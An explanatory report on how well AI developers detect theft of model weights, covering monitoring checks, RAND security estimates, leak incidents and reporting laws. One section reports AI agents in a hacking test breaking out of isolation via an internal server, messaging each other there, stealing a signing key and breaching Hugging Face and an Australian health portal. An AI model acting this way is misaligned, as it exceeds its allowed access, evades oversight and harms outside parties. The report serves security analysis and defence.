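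They designed a check that uses that predictability. A separate, trusted machine re-runs a random sample of customers' requests and flags answers that the model would not have given. They tested the check on models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, they estimate that it would increase the time needed to steal the weights undetected from about one day to more than 200.

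That is a large improvement, and 200 days is longer than the median espionage case in Mandiant's records. But it is about half the average stay in the BRICKSTORM campaign, so an intruder who stayed that long might still finish the theft. The estimate also assumes that the logs are trustworthy and that the thief has no other way to get the data out, such as stealing a storage device. The largest model in the tests was about 30 times smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the example.

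None of these measures would reveal the theft of a developer's research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers, with methods, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart notes that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A company could therefore monitor its weights well and still not notice that a competitor had learned how to train a similar model.

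### What experts have estimated

RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of attack. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security. They do not measure how likely the victim is to notice, so they can't be converted into the odds that a developer would detect a theft.

The experts' views on prevention are also consistent with very different guesses about detection. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed on what it would take to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

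RAND's one broad claim about detection is that most advanced persistent threats, its term for patient and well-resourced intruders, stay for years before anyone discovers them. That is much longer than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. Part of the gap could come from intrusions that commercial investigators never see, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. But the source RAND cites is a study of undisclosed software flaws and the tools that exploit them, not of how long intruders stay, so the claim is weak evidence against Mandiant's figure.

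Developers could produce better evidence themselves. At SL4, RAND asks them to have software among the protected machines repeatedly try to contact the internet, and to have a team search manually for ways to get data out. RAND intends these attempts mainly to find gaps in the barriers, but the attempts would also test detection if the security staff had no warning.

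## What AI developers have noticed and missed so far

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights. Such a theft could still have happened, because it would become public only if it were both discovered and disclosed.

If 30% of such thefts are eventually discovered and half of those discoveries become public, each theft has a 15% chance of reaching the news. If states had carried out five thefts, there would be a 44% chance that the public had heard of none of them. That chance falls to 20% for ten thefts and 4% for twenty. The discovery and publicity rates are invented, but with any similar figures, the lack of public reports is good evidence against dozens of thefts but not against two or three.

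News about Chinese companies "extracting" American models usually concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A company can distil a model through ordinary customer accounts, without access to its weights.

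Distillation leaves traces in the developer's own traffic, unlike the use of stolen weights. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent sent nearly three million exchanges a day.

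Distillation could also hide the theft of a model. If a foreign model began to answer like Claude, Anthropic might struggle to tell whether the model's developers had trained it on Claude's answers or started from a stolen copy of Claude.

### Five incidents at AI developers

Nobody has shown that any of these incidents was a state theft of weights, but each gives some evidence of what a developer notices.

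| Incident | Earliest known date | When it came to light | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on Google's AI computing systems | May 21, 2022 | December 2023 | Google |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Not published |
| Weights of Meta's LLaMA | After February 24, 2023 | March 3, 2023 | Readers of a public message board |
| Weights of a Mistral model | Unknown | Late January 2024 | Users who tried the leaked model |
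| Use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | By April 21, 2026 | Apparently journalists |

The intrusion at OpenAI shows that a developer can keep a breach it has discovered from the public for more than a year. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) relays a *New York Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that a hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the breach until July 2024.

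Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI did not alert the FBI and did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. It's unclear how OpenAI reached that view without help from the police or an intelligence agency. The press accounts don't establish who noticed the intrusion or how long the hacker had access.

### Nineteen months of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. According to the US Justice Department's March 2024 indictment, he began uploading files on May 21, 2022 and finished the main series of uploads on May 2, 2023, by which time he had taken more than 500 files. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

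Ding was allowed to read the files. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Security software that looks for particular files leaving the company would have had little to match, and Google laptops routinely upload data to Google accounts.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He told the investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. On December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his past activity on its network and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first of them.

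That search worked because Google still had the records. If Google had kept logs for only 90 days, those available on December 29 would have gone back only to September 30, almost five months after the main series of uploads ended. Investigators might have seen only the December upload, for which Ding already had an explanation.

Google found Ding's theft on its own, so this counts as internal detection. But its own alert had led only to a conversation and a signed promise, and the company looked further back only after news from a conference in Beijing. A large set of weights would be harder to disguise as a few PDFs, though an employee with Ding's access and patience could send it in pieces.

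### Copies that turned up in public

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

Meta could not have caught this leak by watching for unusual transfers out of its network, because it had sent the weights to the recipients on purpose and the leaked copy came from someone else's computer. Meta learned of the leak quickly only because the leaker wanted other people to have the file.

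Mistral, a French developer, lost a model in a similar way. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Users who tried it noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's closed models. Within a few days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model.

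Mensch said the copy was watermarked, meaning Mistral had marked it so it could be identified later. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, but only once the developer has the leaked copy or can query it. The date the employee made the copy is not public, so the time until its discovery is unknown.

The leaked file was also compressed. The model had about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits each but only about 35 GB at 4 bits. The compressed version was still good enough for people to recognise the model and want it. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs to copy far less data than the full size of the weights.

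### Two weeks inside a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations. A small group of outsiders got access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. They shared a private chat channel about unreleased models, and apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones.

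Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on April 21.

VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* dates the first access to April 7, 14 days before publication. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. That wording and the group's continued access suggest that the company first heard of the intrusion from the journalists, but don't prove it, because companies sometimes leave intruders connected in order to watch them.

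The group used the model without taking its weights. This should have made the group easier for Anthropic to detect, since every request had to go to a running copy of the model. But the requests came through a supplier that was supposed to have access, and a few curious users asking harmless questions would look much like the supplier's own staff. They also sent too few requests to stand out by volume, as the 3,500 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba did.

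All the public details come from Bloomberg's reporting. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of when it began.

### The alarms in OpenAI's research network

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke out of the isolated machines where the company was testing them. No state was behind this, but OpenAI has since published a detailed account of its alerts that may be the best public record of how an AI developer responds to an intruder in its research network.

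The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They had no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch approved software from an internal server called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in that server to get out, and left one another messages on it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
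|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory and exchanged messages there | An internal team saw messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Gained an administrator's rights over Artifactory | An alert the next day; staff traced the activity to the test and let it run |
| July 4 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | A second alert; staff found the takeover and shut the server down |
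| July 8 | Reached the internet again by another route | Tests had resumed on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | Nothing that led to a response |
| July 19 | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert on unusual account activity; OpenAI stopped the tests |

OpenAI's tools raised an alert within a day of the takeover in June, much sooner than in most of the state intrusions described above. But staff attributed the activity to a hacking test, where hacking was expected, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Nine days passed between the takeover and the discovery that the agents controlled the server.

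Even then, the managers responsible for security incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Administrators and security staff at the federal agency in CISA's test likewise each had only part of the evidence. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

While investigating the July 19 alert, OpenAI found that agents in an earlier test run had also sent Artifactory's signing key to an outside site, and that agents had used the key to forge an administrator's token. As in the Storm-0558 case, the key's owner learned it had leaked only while tracing how it had been used. A key is tiny compared with a set of weights, so this leak is not direct evidence about limits on large transfers.

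A careful state intruder would probably be harder to notice than these agents, which overloaded a server and left messages where staff could read them. But he could not count on staff mistaking his activity for one of the company's own experiments unless he broke into the machines where such experiments run. Those machines are a good place to hide if the developer regularly tests its models' hacking skills, because an attack there can look like a test.

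### Which victims noticed the agents

Hugging Face found the intrusion before anyone told it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits monitoring in which a language model sorts security alerts, and describes the culprit as an unknown AI system. The blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside, including a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a worried customer. The two companies had been investigating different parts of the same intrusion, and OpenAI connected them on July 20, when it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face reported that the name of OpenAI's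 server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurer, on June 19. The Australian government did not notice. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching through billions of test and training runs, but did not email the responsible agency until September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later, 84 days after the breach. The agent had read file names and unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's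 inquiry will examine why its systems missed the agent. Anthropic and Google also disclosed intrusions by their own agents months after they happened.

### What developers must report

Three sets of rules require or ask developers to report some thefts of model weights. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

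| Rules | Thefts of weights they cover | Deadline | When the deadline starts to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breaches, including the copying of weights out of the company | 5 days | When the developer becomes aware of it |

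In all three, the duty to report starts only when the developer knows of a theft, so a theft it never discovered would never have to be reported. If it discovered a theft after 122 days, the median for Mandiant's espionage cases, a report would be due under the EU code on day 127.

California's condition about death or injury leaves out the most likely kind of theft by a government. A government that copied a model and quietly used it for research or spying might not injure anyone, at least not in a way that anybody could trace to the copy. The developer could then know about the theft and have no duty under this part of the law to report it to California.

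In June 2025, New York's legislature first passed a broader text, which covered a theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of serious harm, even if no harm had happened yet. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version appears to have the same gap.

The 2025 text also started the 72 hours once a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That helps in cases like Cloudflare's, where the company could see that intruders had packed up its code but not whether the code had left its systems. If the 72 hours started only after a confirmed discovery, a developer with poor logs would have a reason to keep calling its evidence inconclusive.

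Even if a developer reports a theft, the public may not learn of it. California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027. Companies might report more freely if they don't fear bad publicity, but the reports won't help outsiders tell whether a particular developer has lost its weights.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The EU code comes closer to detection, because its signatories agree to monitor access to stored weights and to raise an alert when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage. Such an alert could reveal an employee copying a model to his own drive, but it would not reveal an intruder who sent the weights out from a server meant to hold them.
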